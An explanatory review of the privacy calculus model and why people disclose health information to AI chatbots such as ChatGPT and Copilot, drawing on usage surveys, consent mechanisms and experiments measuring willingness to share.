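# The privacy calculus and user consent when people share health information with AI chatbots

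## What people tell AI chatbots about their health

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot converse in ordinary language using large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text. These three are general-purpose products, but many of the questions people ask them are about illness, medicines and test results. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that healthcare made up more than 5% of ChatGPT messages in January 2026, and that one in four of the product's 800 million or more regular users asked about it each week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of more than 300 million people a week. These are the company's own figures and depend on what it counts as a health question.

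People who ask a chatbot about their health usually reveal something about it. Health disclosure means giving a chatbot information about one's own health by typing it, uploading a document or connecting a medical record. In the United States, what a patient tells a doctor is protected by HIPAA, the health privacy law that binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. HIPAA does not apply to the companies behind the popular chatbots, according to *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Users' privacy therefore depends largely on what each company promises and what each user agrees to. To explain why people disclose anyway, researchers often start from the privacy calculus, a model in which a person discloses information when expected benefits outweigh perceived risks.

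### Typing, uploading and connecting

Suppose a 45-year-old woman's clinic posts her blood results online. The only result out of range is ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, which is about twice the upper limit. Her appointment is nine days away, so she opens a chatbot.

Someone who asks a chatbot only what a high ALT means reveals almost nothing about herself, since a nursing student might ask the same question. But the possible causes include fatty liver, medication and alcohol, so she gets a more useful answer if she adds that she takes a statin and drinks wine most evenings. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) describes a similar spectrum, from a general question about cholesterol to a user who describes persistent headaches and lists their medications. The researchers sorted more than 500,000 Copilot health conversations from January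 2026 by purpose. General information was the largest category, at over 40%, while nearly one in five conversations dealt with particular symptoms, test results or conditions. The researchers treat that last figure as a lower bound, because people often phrase a private worry as a general question. About one in eight of the symptom conversations asked for a plain explanation of lab or imaging results. One in seven of the symptom and condition conversations concerned somebody else, such as a child, a parent or a partner, who may have had no say in sharing the information.

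People tend to type health information into chatbots a little at a time, which makes it hard to count. Researchers paid about 1,250 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, and two studies of this data reached very different totals. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) classified about 8% of the conversations as being about health, and found that between 46% and 64% of these, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) left out the lightest users and looked for personal health information in conversations on any topic. Its classifier flagged 21% of 179,057 conversations.

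Much of the gap comes from the definition. In about two-fifths of the flagged conversations, the only or main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation that the user mentioned to frame a health or fitness question. Another quarter concerned diet, exercise, sleep and similar topics. The classifier scored just under 7% of the total at the level of active symptoms or higher. Within the flagged group, 8% disclosed a stigmatised matter, such as mental illness, reproductive health or drug use, and almost 9% named a particular hospital or doctor. People who will share their entire chat history for money are probably less concerned about privacy than most, so neither team's percentages should be generalised to all users.

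Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model read each user's earlier conversations and list the lasting facts in them, such as chronic conditions, mental state, family situation and finances. When they judged ChatGPT's health answers again using that list, the share they rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. They were studying the safety of the answers, but the result also implies that remarks scattered over months can add up to a medically revealing profile that the user never set out to write.

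The woman with the abnormal ALT could instead upload the report, which saves her from copying out numbers and lets the chatbot read the whole panel together. The report also includes details she probably wouldn't have typed, perhaps her full name, her date of birth, the clinic, the doctor who ordered the test and thirty results that nobody is worried about. The Star reports that Mollie Kerr, 26, saw hormone imbalances in her blood work, was too scared to wait for her doctor and, with some unease, pasted the full report into ChatGPT. It responded that a pituitary tumour or a related rare condition was most likely, but an MRI found no tumour. In the same article, one man had uploaded five years of records and another fifteen. In the US, 41% of people who use AI for health information told the health policy organisation KFF they had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar material.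 Some people remove their names first, but a sufficiently detailed record can sometimes still be traced to its owner.

Her third option is to connect her medical record so that the chatbot can consult it directly. Microsoft launched a service for this, Copilot Health, in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*). According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, a partner company, HealthEx, verifies the user's identity and searches for her records across a network of more than 50,000 US provider organisations. Once she has linked them, Copilot Health can use them in its conversations with her. ChatGPT now offers a similar connection, which lets it compare a new result with earlier ones. This is useful for a liver test, because an ALT level that has been stable for six years means something different from one that has doubled since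 the spring. In exchange, the chatbot may gain access to parts of her history that have nothing to do with her liver.

How precisely a user can choose what to share depends on how she shares it. When she types, she chooses each fact. When she uploads a document, she shares everything else in it too. When she connects a health record, she chooses only the source, and new entries may appear there later that she has not yet seen. Each method takes less effort than the one before, but also gives her fewer occasions when she might stop and think.

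### What Americans report: the Pew survey of June 2026

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026 whether they used chatbots for any of eight health and medical reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults use one for at least one of these reasons. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly two in three chatbot users turn to them for health. The table shows the share of all adults and of chatbot users who use one for each reason.

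| Reason for using a chatbot | % of US adults | % of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28 | 55 |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25 | 50 |
| To get information about treatments | 22 | 44 |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22 | 43 |
| To learn more about a diagnosis | 22 | 42 |
| To help understand lab results | 20 | 39 |
| To get health information they are uncomfortable talking about | 18 | 35 |
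| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15 | 29 |

Most of the reasons in the table for using a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor are that it is fast, cheap and available. But 18% use one to get information they are uncomfortable talking about, which may be the table's most important finding for privacy. A chatbot appeals to them partly because there is no person on the other side. That can make it feel private, and people presumably save their embarrassing or stigmatised questions for it.

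Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and over, although older people generally have more illness to ask about. Use is also higher among college graduates (44%) than among people with a high school education or less (23%). The widest gap in the survey is between people who feel more excited than concerned about the spread of AI, 60% of whom use chatbots for health, and those who feel more concerned, 21% of whom do.

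Pew asked the 1,306 chatbot health users two further questions. Of these users, 47% called the information they get extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. When asked about sharing personal information about their health with a chatbot, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. The margin of error for this group is around three points, so the most and least comfortable groups are about the same size.

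Pew Research Center's (2026) question, "How comfortable would you be", asks people to imagine sharing health information, though some of them must already have done it. The answers therefore combine people who have pasted in three blood tests with people who have only asked about vitamin D. Discomfort could also have several causes, since a person may fear hackers, advertisers, an employer or a wrong answer. Pew asked only people who already use chatbots for health, and the gap between the excited and the concerned suggests that many of the wariest Americans were not included. The 26% figure therefore probably understates unease in the population as a whole.

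Research on what attracts people to these tools and what deters them also pays more attention to the risk of wrong answers than to what happens to the information people share. Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, reviewed 27 studies. Clear presentation was an attraction in 11 of them, and speed or easy access in 8. Doubts about credibility were a barrier in 13, and worries about privacy or data security in only 4. These counts do not measure how strongly people feel, and a study that did not cover privacy would not report it as a barrier.

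### Concern, knowledge and consent

Privacy concern is worry about how one's personal information is collected and used. Knowledge of data practices means correct beliefs about what a company does with user data and what the law lets it do. A person can have either without the other. A privacy lawyer might understand a company's data practices and not be worried about them. Someone who believes that HIPAA covers whatever she tells ChatGPT lacks knowledge on that point, whether or not she is worried. Kerr told the Times that she knew her information was sensitive, and she felt uneasy about pasting it in, but this does not show whether she knew which law applied or whether OpenAI might use the conversation to train a future model.

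A consent-based safeguard, such as a privacy policy, permission screen or opt-out, works only through the user's agreement or refusal. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users opt out of having their chats used for training. By default, it also asks permission before using a connected medical record, though users can choose to always allow access. An opt-out helps the woman with the liver test only if she knows it exists, understands what it covers and uses it, whereas encryption protects her test result even if she has read nothing about it.

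These definitions separate the question of whether perceived benefits and risks predict what people share from the question of whether people know enough for their agreement to protect them. Researchers can test the first by asking people how useful and how risky they think a chatbot is, then checking whether the answers are associated with willingness to disclose. *LLMs for health* (2026) did this with participants who read scenarios about particular health conditions. Testing the second requires comparing what people believe with the companies' actual practices and with the law.

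Even if the privacy calculus predicts what people disclose, it doesn't show that they understand what they are consenting to, because it is based on perceived risk, and false perceptions can influence behaviour as reliably as true ones. For example, a woman with a high ALT result might believe that chatbot companies must keep medical information confidential, as her doctor does. She sees little risk and a large benefit, so she uploads her report. Her neighbour has the same result but keeps it to herself because she believes the company sells everything to insurers. The model predicts both decisions correctly, yet both women may be wrong about the company, and the first has agreed to something she doesn't understand. Across a thousand such people, perceived risk could predict disclosure just as well if all of them had the facts wrong.

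Users may misunderstand what a chatbot keeps about them. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries in ChatGPT's saved memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. About 41% contained health information. In over 95% of cases, the message just before the entry did not ask ChatGPT to remember anything. Users who consider only the risk of mentioning a symptom in one conversation may therefore overlook the risk that ChatGPT will keep it for later ones. It is unknown how many users did so, because the researchers searched the messages for phrases such as "remember this" and did not ask the users, some of whom may have known that memory was on.

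People might disclose out of habit, or because a frightening result leaves them little patience for weighing risks and benefits, and still understand the terms quite well. Stephanie Landa, another of the patients in the Times report, has metastatic appendix cancer. For a while she painstakingly removed identifying details from her test results before giving them to ChatGPT. Then, given her prognosis, she decided she no longer really cared. Her choice fits the privacy calculus, since the risk now mattered less to her and the benefit had not shrunk, but it doesn't show whether she knew what the company could do with her results.

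## Stating what the privacy calculus predicts

Landa's decision fits the privacy calculus, but the opposite decision would have fit it too. If she had kept removing her name from every test result, a researcher could have said that the risk still mattered more to her than the trouble. Testing the model requires a version strict enough that someone's decision could contradict it.

### From a "calculus of behavior" to a survey model

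The idea goes back to Laufer and Wolfe, who wrote in 1977 about a "calculus of behavior" that people go through before they reveal something about themselves. In *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 studies that use the model, Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) explain that Laufer and Wolfe thought the harm from disclosure could come later and was hard to foresee. People cannot be sure how well they will manage the information later or predict how society and technology will change. Laufer and Wolfe were writing about life offline, but both points apply to chatbots. Someone who types in a diagnosis today does not know who will own the company in five years or what products it will sell.

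Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, applied the idea to companies that collect data on their customers. In their account, customers weigh the benefits of disclosure against its drawbacks, and they disclose more readily when they know that a company handles personal information by fair procedures. Customers deal with strangers whose conduct they usually can't check, so fair procedures help create the trust that friends get from knowing each other. Because the effect depends on customers' awareness of the procedures, a reassuring notice might make them just as willing to disclose to a company that ignored it.

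Most later researchers borrow from Dinev and Hart's (2006) version of the privacy calculus, in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*. They surveyed 369 people about their willingness to give the personal information that online transactions require. They measured two factors expected to discourage disclosure, perceived Internet risk and concern about privacy online, and two expected to encourage it, trust in the Internet and personal interest in what it offered. People who saw more risk were more concerned and less willing to disclose. People with more trust and interest were more willing, and together these two factors could outweigh the perceived risk.

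Dinev and Hart asked people about the Internet as a whole and about their disclosure intention, meaning what they say they would share. As Anderson and Agarwal (2011) point out in *The Digitization of Healthcare*, this approach gives little insight into disclosure to a particular recipient or of a particular kind of information. A person can trust the Internet enough to buy shoes online and still not want a chatbot company to know that she takes antidepressants.

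### The decision rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to disclose if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit a person expects, p is the probability she attaches to some harm, and L is how bad she thinks that harm would be. It is a stripped-down relative of expectancy theory, a psychological account of motivation in which people consider the value of all the possible outcomes of an act and try to get the best total. Where she can imagine several harms, she adds up a p × L for each.

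Suppose an explanation tonight instead of in nine days is worth $40 to the woman with the raised ALT result. She worries that a life insurer might learn about the wine, which she thinks would cost her $5,000, and she puts the chance at 1 in 500. Her expected harm is $10, less than the $40 benefit, so the privacy calculus predicts that she will type the information into the chatbot. If her neighbour differs only in putting the chance at 1 in 50, the neighbour's expected harm is $100, and the calculus predicts that she will not share it.

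The rule also applies to each fact separately. Mentioning the wine may improve the answer a lot, but including the clinic's address from the top of the lab report will not improve it. Someone who followed the rule would share the useful details and remove the rest, unless removing it took more effort than it was worth. Because p multiplies L, a person who is certain that nobody else will ever see the conversation (p = 0) has no reason to hold back anything, however embarrassing.

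### Scales and paths

Survey researchers rarely ask anyone for a probability or a dollar figure. They ask people to rate statements, typically from 1 to 7, and average the answers to several similar statements into one score. A statement about risk might be "Sharing my health information with this chatbot could cause me problems". Anderson and Agarwal measured willingness with three such scales, running from unlikely to likely, from not probable to probable and from unwilling to willing. The researchers then estimate an equation of roughly this form:

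willingness = a + (b × benefit score) − (c × risk score) + error

Here b is the average rise in willingness associated with one more point of perceived benefit among people with the same risk score, and c is the corresponding fall for risk. In a path model, researchers draw such relationships as arrows between scores and estimate a coefficient for each arrow. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*, used a path model to study automated calls that Chinese hospitals make to mothers after childbirth. In their model, the warmth and competence that 395 participants perceived in the voice affected the benefits and risks they perceived, which in turn affected their intention to disclose information. Perceived benefit had a stronger effect on that intention than perceived risk.

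The equation leaves out some of the information in the rule. A single risk score blends the probability of a loss, p, with its size, L, so it doesn't distinguish a likely nuisance from an unlikely disaster. The benefit and risk scores also have no common unit, so someone who rates both a 4 is not necessarily indifferent, and the researcher cannot tell whether their benefit exceeded their risk. Researchers can still use the equation to establish that people with higher benefit scores are, on average, more willing to share.

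It also gives everyone the same c. Under the rule, though, doubling the neighbourhood's estimate of the risk would affect people differently. If the perceived expected harm rose from $10 to $20, the woman with the $40 benefit would still share, but someone with only $15 to gain would stop. Kezer and colleagues argue in *Getting the privacy calculus right* (2022) that conventional methods cannot account for joint effects of this kind. They propose response surface analysis, which adds squared terms and a benefit-times-risk term to the equation and maps the predicted disclosure for every combination of benefit and risk scores.

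The benefit and risk scores may also not be independent. In *Information privacy and correlates*, Dinev, Xu and colleagues (2013) later proposed a model in which perceived risk depends on the expected benefits and on how sensitive the information is. If wanting an answer makes sharing seem less risky, part of the effect of benefit will show up in the risk score.

### What health adds

Anderson and Agarwal tested the model on health information. They surveyed 1,089 US adults, including 313 cancer patients, a group the researchers had sought out. Each respondent read 27 short scenarios, which combined three kinds of information (general health, mental health, genetic), three purposes (patient care, research, marketing) and three requesters (a hospital, a drug company, a government health agency). After each scenario, respondents rated how willing they were to give access to their information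 in electronic form.

Trust in electronic storage had a correlation of 0.45 with willingness to share. The correlation for privacy concern was only −0.06, although concern still had a statistically significant effect in the full analysis. Concern lowered willingness less when the information was for patient care than when it was for research or marketing, and more when a government agency was asking than when a hospital or drug company was. So the same worried person may share a record for one purpose and refuse to share it for another, as one would expect from a trade-off. But the scenarios stated the purpose each time, whereas chatbot users type their symptoms to get an answer and may not be thinking about the company's other purposes.

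Respondents were as willing to share mental health information as general health information, even if they reported depression. Anderson and Agarwal had expected a difference, and suggest that people may regard all health information as equally sensitive.

They also asked how respondents' current health made them feel, using 15 items on anger, disgust, fear, sadness and joy. Those with more negative feelings were more willing to disclose, while positive feelings made no significant difference. The calculus could explain this if unhappy patients are sicker and so have more to gain. The researchers allowed for this by including the number of doctor's appointments in the analysis. It had no detectable effect, and the effect of negative feelings remained. But the number of appointments is a crude measure of illness, and the survey didn't directly measure how much good people thought disclosure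 would do them. The researchers argue instead that fear or sadness affects the decision directly. Someone frightened about her health may concentrate on getting better and pay little attention to how likely the help or harm is, in which case p drops out of the rule.

Their last test asked everyone to imagine a colon cancer diagnosis and a drug company's request for their information for clinical trial research. Respondents who already had some form of cancer averaged 5.37 on the seven-point scale, and the others 5.06. Anderson and Agarwal conclude that healthy people underestimate how far a diagnosis would change their privacy decisions. The difference is small, and the test compared different people, since nobody answered both before and after falling ill. Cancer patients may have scored higher simply because they know more about clinical trials. Still, if the conclusion is right, a privacy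 setting that someone chose while well may not be the one they would choose just after a diagnosis, and vice versa.

### Correlation, weighing and accuracy

When researchers say that the privacy calculus "explains" disclosure, they may mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

The weakest prediction is that people who rate the benefits higher and the risks lower tend to disclose more, a correlation that an ordinary survey can test. Of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed, 95 found a statistically significant relationship between perceived costs and disclosure, and 24 did not. That is decent support, although counting significant results doesn't show how large the effects were, and null results may be less likely to be published. Only five of the studies concerned e-health, and eleven concerned AI services. Most examined intention or willingness to disclose (71 studies),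 while 32 examined disclosure behaviour.

A stronger claim is that people weigh the benefits against the risks. The correlation doesn't establish this, because other processes could also produce it. Someone who likes AI may, for that reason alone, rate its benefits high and its risks low, and share freely. This could explain the large gap in health use that Pew found between Americans excited by AI and those concerned about it. Someone who has already uploaded five years of records may also play down the risks afterwards, so that the disclosure affects the rating. To show that people weigh the two, researchers would have to change the benefits or the risks and see how decisions change. They might offer a visibly better answer to people who add their medication list, and measure how much extra risk people accept for it. They could also test for the pattern in the $40 and $15 example, where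 the same warning deters people with little to gain but not those with more to gain.

The strongest claim is that people weigh benefits and risks using roughly accurate estimates of B, p and L. A consent-based safeguard depends on this claim, but ratings cannot establish it because they record only what people believe. Even people with correct beliefs may give too much weight to getting an answer tonight, a tendency economists call present bias. Some of the quantities may also be unknowable, if Laufer and Wolfe were right that people often cannot foresee the consequences of disclosure.

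### Predictions for health chatbots

*LLMs for health* states the basic predictions as two hypotheses. Higher perceived benefits should go with a stronger intention to use a chatbot for health questions and a greater willingness to disclose health information to it, and higher perceived risks should go with less of both. The paper's examples of risk include both misinformation and loss of privacy, which could affect disclosure in opposite directions. A user who fears a wrong answer may add her age, medicines and recent test results to give the chatbot more information. A test of the privacy calculus therefore has to measure privacy risk separately from the risk of misinformation.

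The table sets out what the rule implies when one factor rises and the others stay the same.

| What rises | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of sharing | More disclosure | People who expect a better answer from adding details add no more of them |
| Perceived privacy risk | Less disclosure | Ratings of this specific risk are unrelated to what people share |
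| Sensitivity of the topic | Less disclosure, among people who think exposure is possible | People rate a topic as more sensitive and share it just as readily |
| Trust in the company | More disclosure, because harm seems less likely | Trust rises and disclosure doesn't, or disclosure rises with no change in perceived risk |
| Stigma attached to the condition | Either direction, depending on which harms and benefits the person sees | Stigma changes disclosure in a way that ratings of harm and benefit do not account for |
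| Distress about one's health | More disclosure, if distress raises the expected benefit | Distressed people share more at the same ratings of benefit and risk |

Holding the other factors constant matters most for perceived risk. Worried people often disclose anyway, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. This does not by itself contradict the model, because the benefit they expect may outweigh their worry. It would count against the model if worried and unworried people who expect the same benefit disclosed equally.

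Anderson and Agarwal found that the kind of health information made no difference to people's willingness to share it. This result may still fit the model's prediction about sensitivity, depending on L. If respondents thought that exposure of their general health record would be as bad as exposure of their mental health record, the model predicts equal willingness. A chatbot study that varied the topic would have to ask participants how sensitive they found each one, rather than assume that depression is more sensitive than high cholesterol. It would also have to check what they believed about confidentiality, because people who think exposure is impossible should show no effect of sensitivity.

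Trust is also hard to place in the rule. Anderson and Agarwal treat it as part of the benefit side, as much earlier research does, whereas Peng and colleagues note that it isn't strictly a benefit. It fits most naturally in p, because if I trust a company, I think it less likely to sell or leak what I tell it. This version predicts that trust increases disclosure by lowering perceived risk. To test this, a study could change how trustworthy the company appears, for instance by showing half the participants a plain promise not to use health chats for advertising, and measure both perceived risk and disclosure. If the promise increased disclosure without changing perceived risk, something other than the calculus would explain the increase, perhaps simple liking or the reassuring look of the page.

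Stigma is the hardest case to predict. Exposure does more harm to someone with HIV or a drug problem, who could lose a job or a relationship over it, and that alone implies less disclosure. But that person may also have more to gain from a chatbot, as the Pew answers about uncomfortable topics suggest. Privacy researchers distinguish concern about what the service provider will do with one's data from concern about what other people will do with it, and Peng and colleagues argue that studies should measure the kind of concern that matches the kind of disclosure. A chatbot greatly reduces concern about other people when someone asks a question, since no receptionist or doctor is listening, but it doesn't reduce concern about the provider. The privacy calculus therefore predicts that a stigmatised condition pushes people towards a chatbot if they mainly fear judgement, and away from it if they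 mainly fear the company or whoever might obtain its data. If a study recorded only the condition and the amount disclosed, the model could be made to fit any result.

### Can the model fail?

If the only evidence for the benefit of disclosing information is the disclosure itself, every decision confirms the privacy calculus, so the calculus can't explain any of them. Suppose a man tells a researcher that giving a chatbot his psychiatric history is very risky, and then does it. A defender of the model can reply that the benefit must have been greater than the risk. If he had refused, the defender would have said that the benefit was smaller. Much everyday talk about privacy makes the same mistake, including the common remark that people "obviously" value convenience more than privacy because they keep using the product.

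Researchers can answer this objection by asking the man what he expects to gain and what he fears, recording which way his ratings point, and only then observing what he does. The model can then be shown wrong, as it was in the 24 studies that found no significant link between costs and disclosure.

A second way to defend the privacy calculus against a failed prediction is to blame the measurement. Peng and colleagues report that 16 of those 24 studies measured costs and disclosure on different or only partly matching dimensions. For example, a study might ask about both social and informational privacy but record only social disclosure. Mismatches were rarer among the 95 studies that did find a link, at 25. The explanation is plausible, since a general worry about the Internet may well predict little about whether someone shares one lab report. But the reviewers identified the pattern by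 looking back at finished studies, and five of the 24 had matching measures and still found no link. On the benefit side, 77 studies found a significant link to disclosure, 34 with measures that did not match and only 20 with measures that did. Matching the measures in advance is a good rule for future studies, but mismatched measures are a weaker reason to discount past failures.

Researchers have also extended the privacy calculus with trust, emotion, social influence and people's confidence in managing their own privacy. Each addition lets the model accommodate results that would have counted against the simpler rule. Anderson and Agarwal describe their work as bringing emotion into the privacy calculus, but one could as fairly say they found something missing from it, since it compares only expected outcomes.

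Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues write in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?* (2017) that many researchers have found privacy decisions to be "often anything but calculated" because people take mental shortcuts. They say this undermines the justification for privacy protections that assume users calculate. Collecting ratings in advance doesn't fully answer this objection, because the ratings could predict a shortcut as well as they predict a calculation. Even if the ratings correlate with people's decisions, it remains uncertain whether people weigh risks against benefits.

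Knijnenburg and colleagues are also uneasy about a newer use of the model, in which software learns how a user trades risk against benefit and adjusts her privacy protection to match. If a chatbot company trained such software on what people had already shared, the circular inference would affect their privacy settings. The software would treat each disclosure as proof that the user had thought it worthwhile, even if she made it in a panic or under a false belief about confidentiality, and would set her permissions accordingly.

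## Testing the prediction against what people say they would share

Most tests of the privacy calculus measure what people say they would disclose. These answers are cheap to collect, and researchers can ask a thousand people about the same illness even if most of them don't have it. Researchers largely agree on the direction of the effects. A Korean study of patient-generated data, *Digital Literacy and Interpersonal Trust as Predictors of Willingness to Share*, describes earlier research as consistently finding that perceived benefits raise willingness to share and perceived risks lower it. Researchers disagree more about the size of each effect, partly because they ask in different ways.

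### An experiment with 1,388 Dutch adults

In *LLMs for health*, Gwenn Beets, Anniek Jansen and colleagues tested the prediction in September 2025 on members of a Dutch research panel. The panel's organisers draw households at random from the population register, so it includes people who would not volunteer for a study of AI. The 1,388 participants had an average age of 51. Of these, 147 had never heard of AI chatbots, and another 389 had heard of them but never used one.

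Half the participants read two short scenarios about physical conditions, and half read two about psychological ones. In each pair, one condition was fairly easy for people to talk about and the other was harder. In one of the physical scenarios, you have anaemia, you have seen a doctor but still have questions, and you start a chat in which the chatbot asks follow-up questions and answers yours. In one of the psychological scenarios, you have an eating disorder, your psychologist has sent a long letter of advice, and you photograph it and ask the chatbot for a summary. The researchers chose the eight conditions from a list of 24, using ratings from a small pretest.

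After each scenario, participants rated on scales from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to share three kinds of personal information, including "your medical data". They also rated a set of possible benefits, such as being able to ask unlimited questions, and ten possible risks, such as a leak of private information. The researchers averaged each set into one score. Benefits averaged 3.65 and risks 3.54, both above the middle of the scale. Willingness to disclose averaged 2.61, a little below the middle.

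### Reading 0.46 and −0.18

The researchers then estimated how willingness to disclose varied with the benefit and risk scores, allowing each participant a separate baseline because each had answered twice. They reported standardised coefficients, which are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Among people with the same risk score, those whose benefit score was one standard deviation higher were on average 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose. The coefficient for risk was −0.18, so perceived risk would have to rise by about 2.6 standard deviations to offset a rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefit.

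The difference is easier to see in points on the scale. One standard deviation was 0.73 points for benefits, 0.61 for risks and about 1 for willingness. If an average participant's benefit score rose from 3.65 to 4.38, her predicted willingness would rise from 2.61 to about 3.07. Offsetting that increase through risk alone would require her risk score to rise 1.6 points from the average of 3.54, to 5.1, which is above the scale's maximum of 5. Part of the gap arises because benefit scores varied more than risk scores. Per point, the predicted change in willingness is closer to 2.1 times as large for benefits as for risks.

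The coefficients describe differences between people's answers, so they don't show that people care 2.6 times as much about benefits as about risks. If everyone in the Netherlands thought chatbots equally risky and held back for that reason, the risk coefficient would still be zero. The average willingness of 2.61, with benefits rated slightly above risks, is compatible with something like that, but also with people seeing no need to tell a chatbot much when they have just been to the doctor.

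The Dutch figures are evidence against the idea that general enthusiasm for AI underlies all of these correlations. If enthusiasm raised benefit ratings and lowered risk ratings, the two scores would be negatively correlated, and each coefficient should shrink once both scores are in the same equation. Instead, both grew slightly, from 0.45 to 0.46 for benefits and from −0.15 to −0.18 for risks. These changes imply a correlation of around +0.06 between the two scores, which is close to zero. However, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which raises both scores and could hide a modest negative correlation.

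Adding personal characteristics to the equation changed the coefficients only a little, to 0.38 for benefits and −0.15 for risks. Age, gender and general health made no detectable difference, but people who had never heard of chatbots were a quarter of a standard deviation less willing to disclose than people who had used them. People who rated their own AI literacy higher were somewhat more willing (0.10). Those with higher eHealth literacy, meaning confidence in finding and judging health information online, were slightly less willing (−0.07). Perhaps people who can already find good information have less reason to tell a chatbot about themselves.

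Both literacy scores are self-ratings. On the AI scale, people rated their ability to do tasks such as recognising an AI application. A person can do that well without knowing how long a company keeps her conversations, so the result doesn't show that people who understand data practices share more.

### Sensitive topics and identifying details

Beets and colleagues did not find the predicted effect of a sensitive topic on willingness to disclose. Participants did see some conditions as more sensitive than others, rating the sensitive physical conditions 3.65 on a five-point scale and the less sensitive ones 2.22. Ratings for psychological conditions differed less, at 3.91 and 3.16, because even the milder ones seemed awkward to discuss. Sensitivity did slightly lower people's intention to use the chatbot at all, from 2.83 to 2.75, but it explained only about a tenth of one per cent of the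 variation in their answers. The sample was large enough to detect small effects, so this is fairly good evidence that the topic matters little to what people say they would share.

*Tapping into Key Drivers* (Kelly, White and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its participants were 216 Australian ChatGPT users, mostly young women and many of them psychology students, recruited between August 2023 and March 2024. Each read four short imagined situations and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to upload the information. The average rating was 3.45 when the situation required little disclosure and 2.59 when it required a lot. It was 3.20 for physical health and 2.84 for mental health. Judging by the published standard errors, the first gap is about half a standard deviation and the second about a fifth.

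But in the Australian study, high disclosure meant including details that identify the user, such as a name and age, while in the Dutch one, high sensitivity meant an illness that is hard to talk about. The two results fit together if people mind being identified more than they mind naming the illness. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study about designing a health chatbot for ethnic minorities, found that its participants were more comfortable giving chatbots sensitive health information than personally identifiable information. In terms of the calculus, a very embarrassing diagnosis may still carry little expected harm if no name is attached, because it seems unlikely that anyone will connect it to the patient. Adding the name makes that more likely.

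The two studies still disagree about mental health. Each Australian participant read about both kinds of illness, whereas each Dutch participant read about only one, and people are more likely to distinguish between things they see side by side. The Australian researchers also told participants beforehand that ChatGPT stores what users enter and uses it to train future versions, which could have made them more cautious, especially about mental health. Kelly and colleagues present their results as evidence against the privacy paradox, but they measured neither worry nor actual disclosure.

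Sensitivity can also depend on who receives the information. Liu, Hu and colleagues, in *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, had 846 people in China try a health chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in March 2024. Participants then rated how acceptable it would be for different recipients to get different kinds of information from such a consultation, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The kind of information made little difference, with averages of 0.37 for mental health information and 0.47 for medical information, a gap that was not statistically significant. Ratings varied more by recipient, averaging 0.78 for healthcare providers, 0.68 for family members, 0.40 for government agencies and 0.21 for the companies that run the models. When the question set no conditions on sharing, such as the user's consent, the average for those companies was below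 zero.

So these participants liked the companies least as recipients, but the company is the one recipient a chatbot user cannot avoid. In the same survey, 619 of the 846 said they had given the test chatbot basic information such as their age, mostly to get more personal advice. These are reports of actual disclosure, though of a very mild kind.

### Stigma, doctors and machines

Many researchers expect people to tell a machine what they would hide from a person. Two earlier surveys cited in *LLMs for health* partly support this. In one, people found chatbots more acceptable for stigmatised conditions than for others. In the other, people who felt more stigma about their health were more willing to disclose to a chatbot. In the Chinese study, 39% of those inclined to use chatbots for health said one reason was that it protected their privacy, since they didn't have to tell anyone.

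Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people, recruited online, to imagine a mental health consultation that opens with the patient feeling cut off from friends and family and ends with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The researchers randomly assigned participants to a doctor in the room, a doctor on a messaging screen or a chatbot called MindGuideBot, using the same script for all three, and asked how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information. Willingness averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. The chatbot did not make people feel less inhibited either.

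The paper's conclusion that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans is too broad, because only the doctor in the room differed significantly from the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was 0.37, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.83, so it may be zero. That comparison is also unreliable because many participants apparently didn't believe they were chatting with a doctor. Asked from 1 to 7 whether they thought they had chatted with a machine, the group with the on-screen doctor averaged 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment does show that people say they would tell more to a doctor sitting opposite them than to a chatbot or a doctor on a phone. The privacy calculus could explain this simply: a doctor who learns that a patient hears voices can do something about it, so the benefit of telling her is larger.

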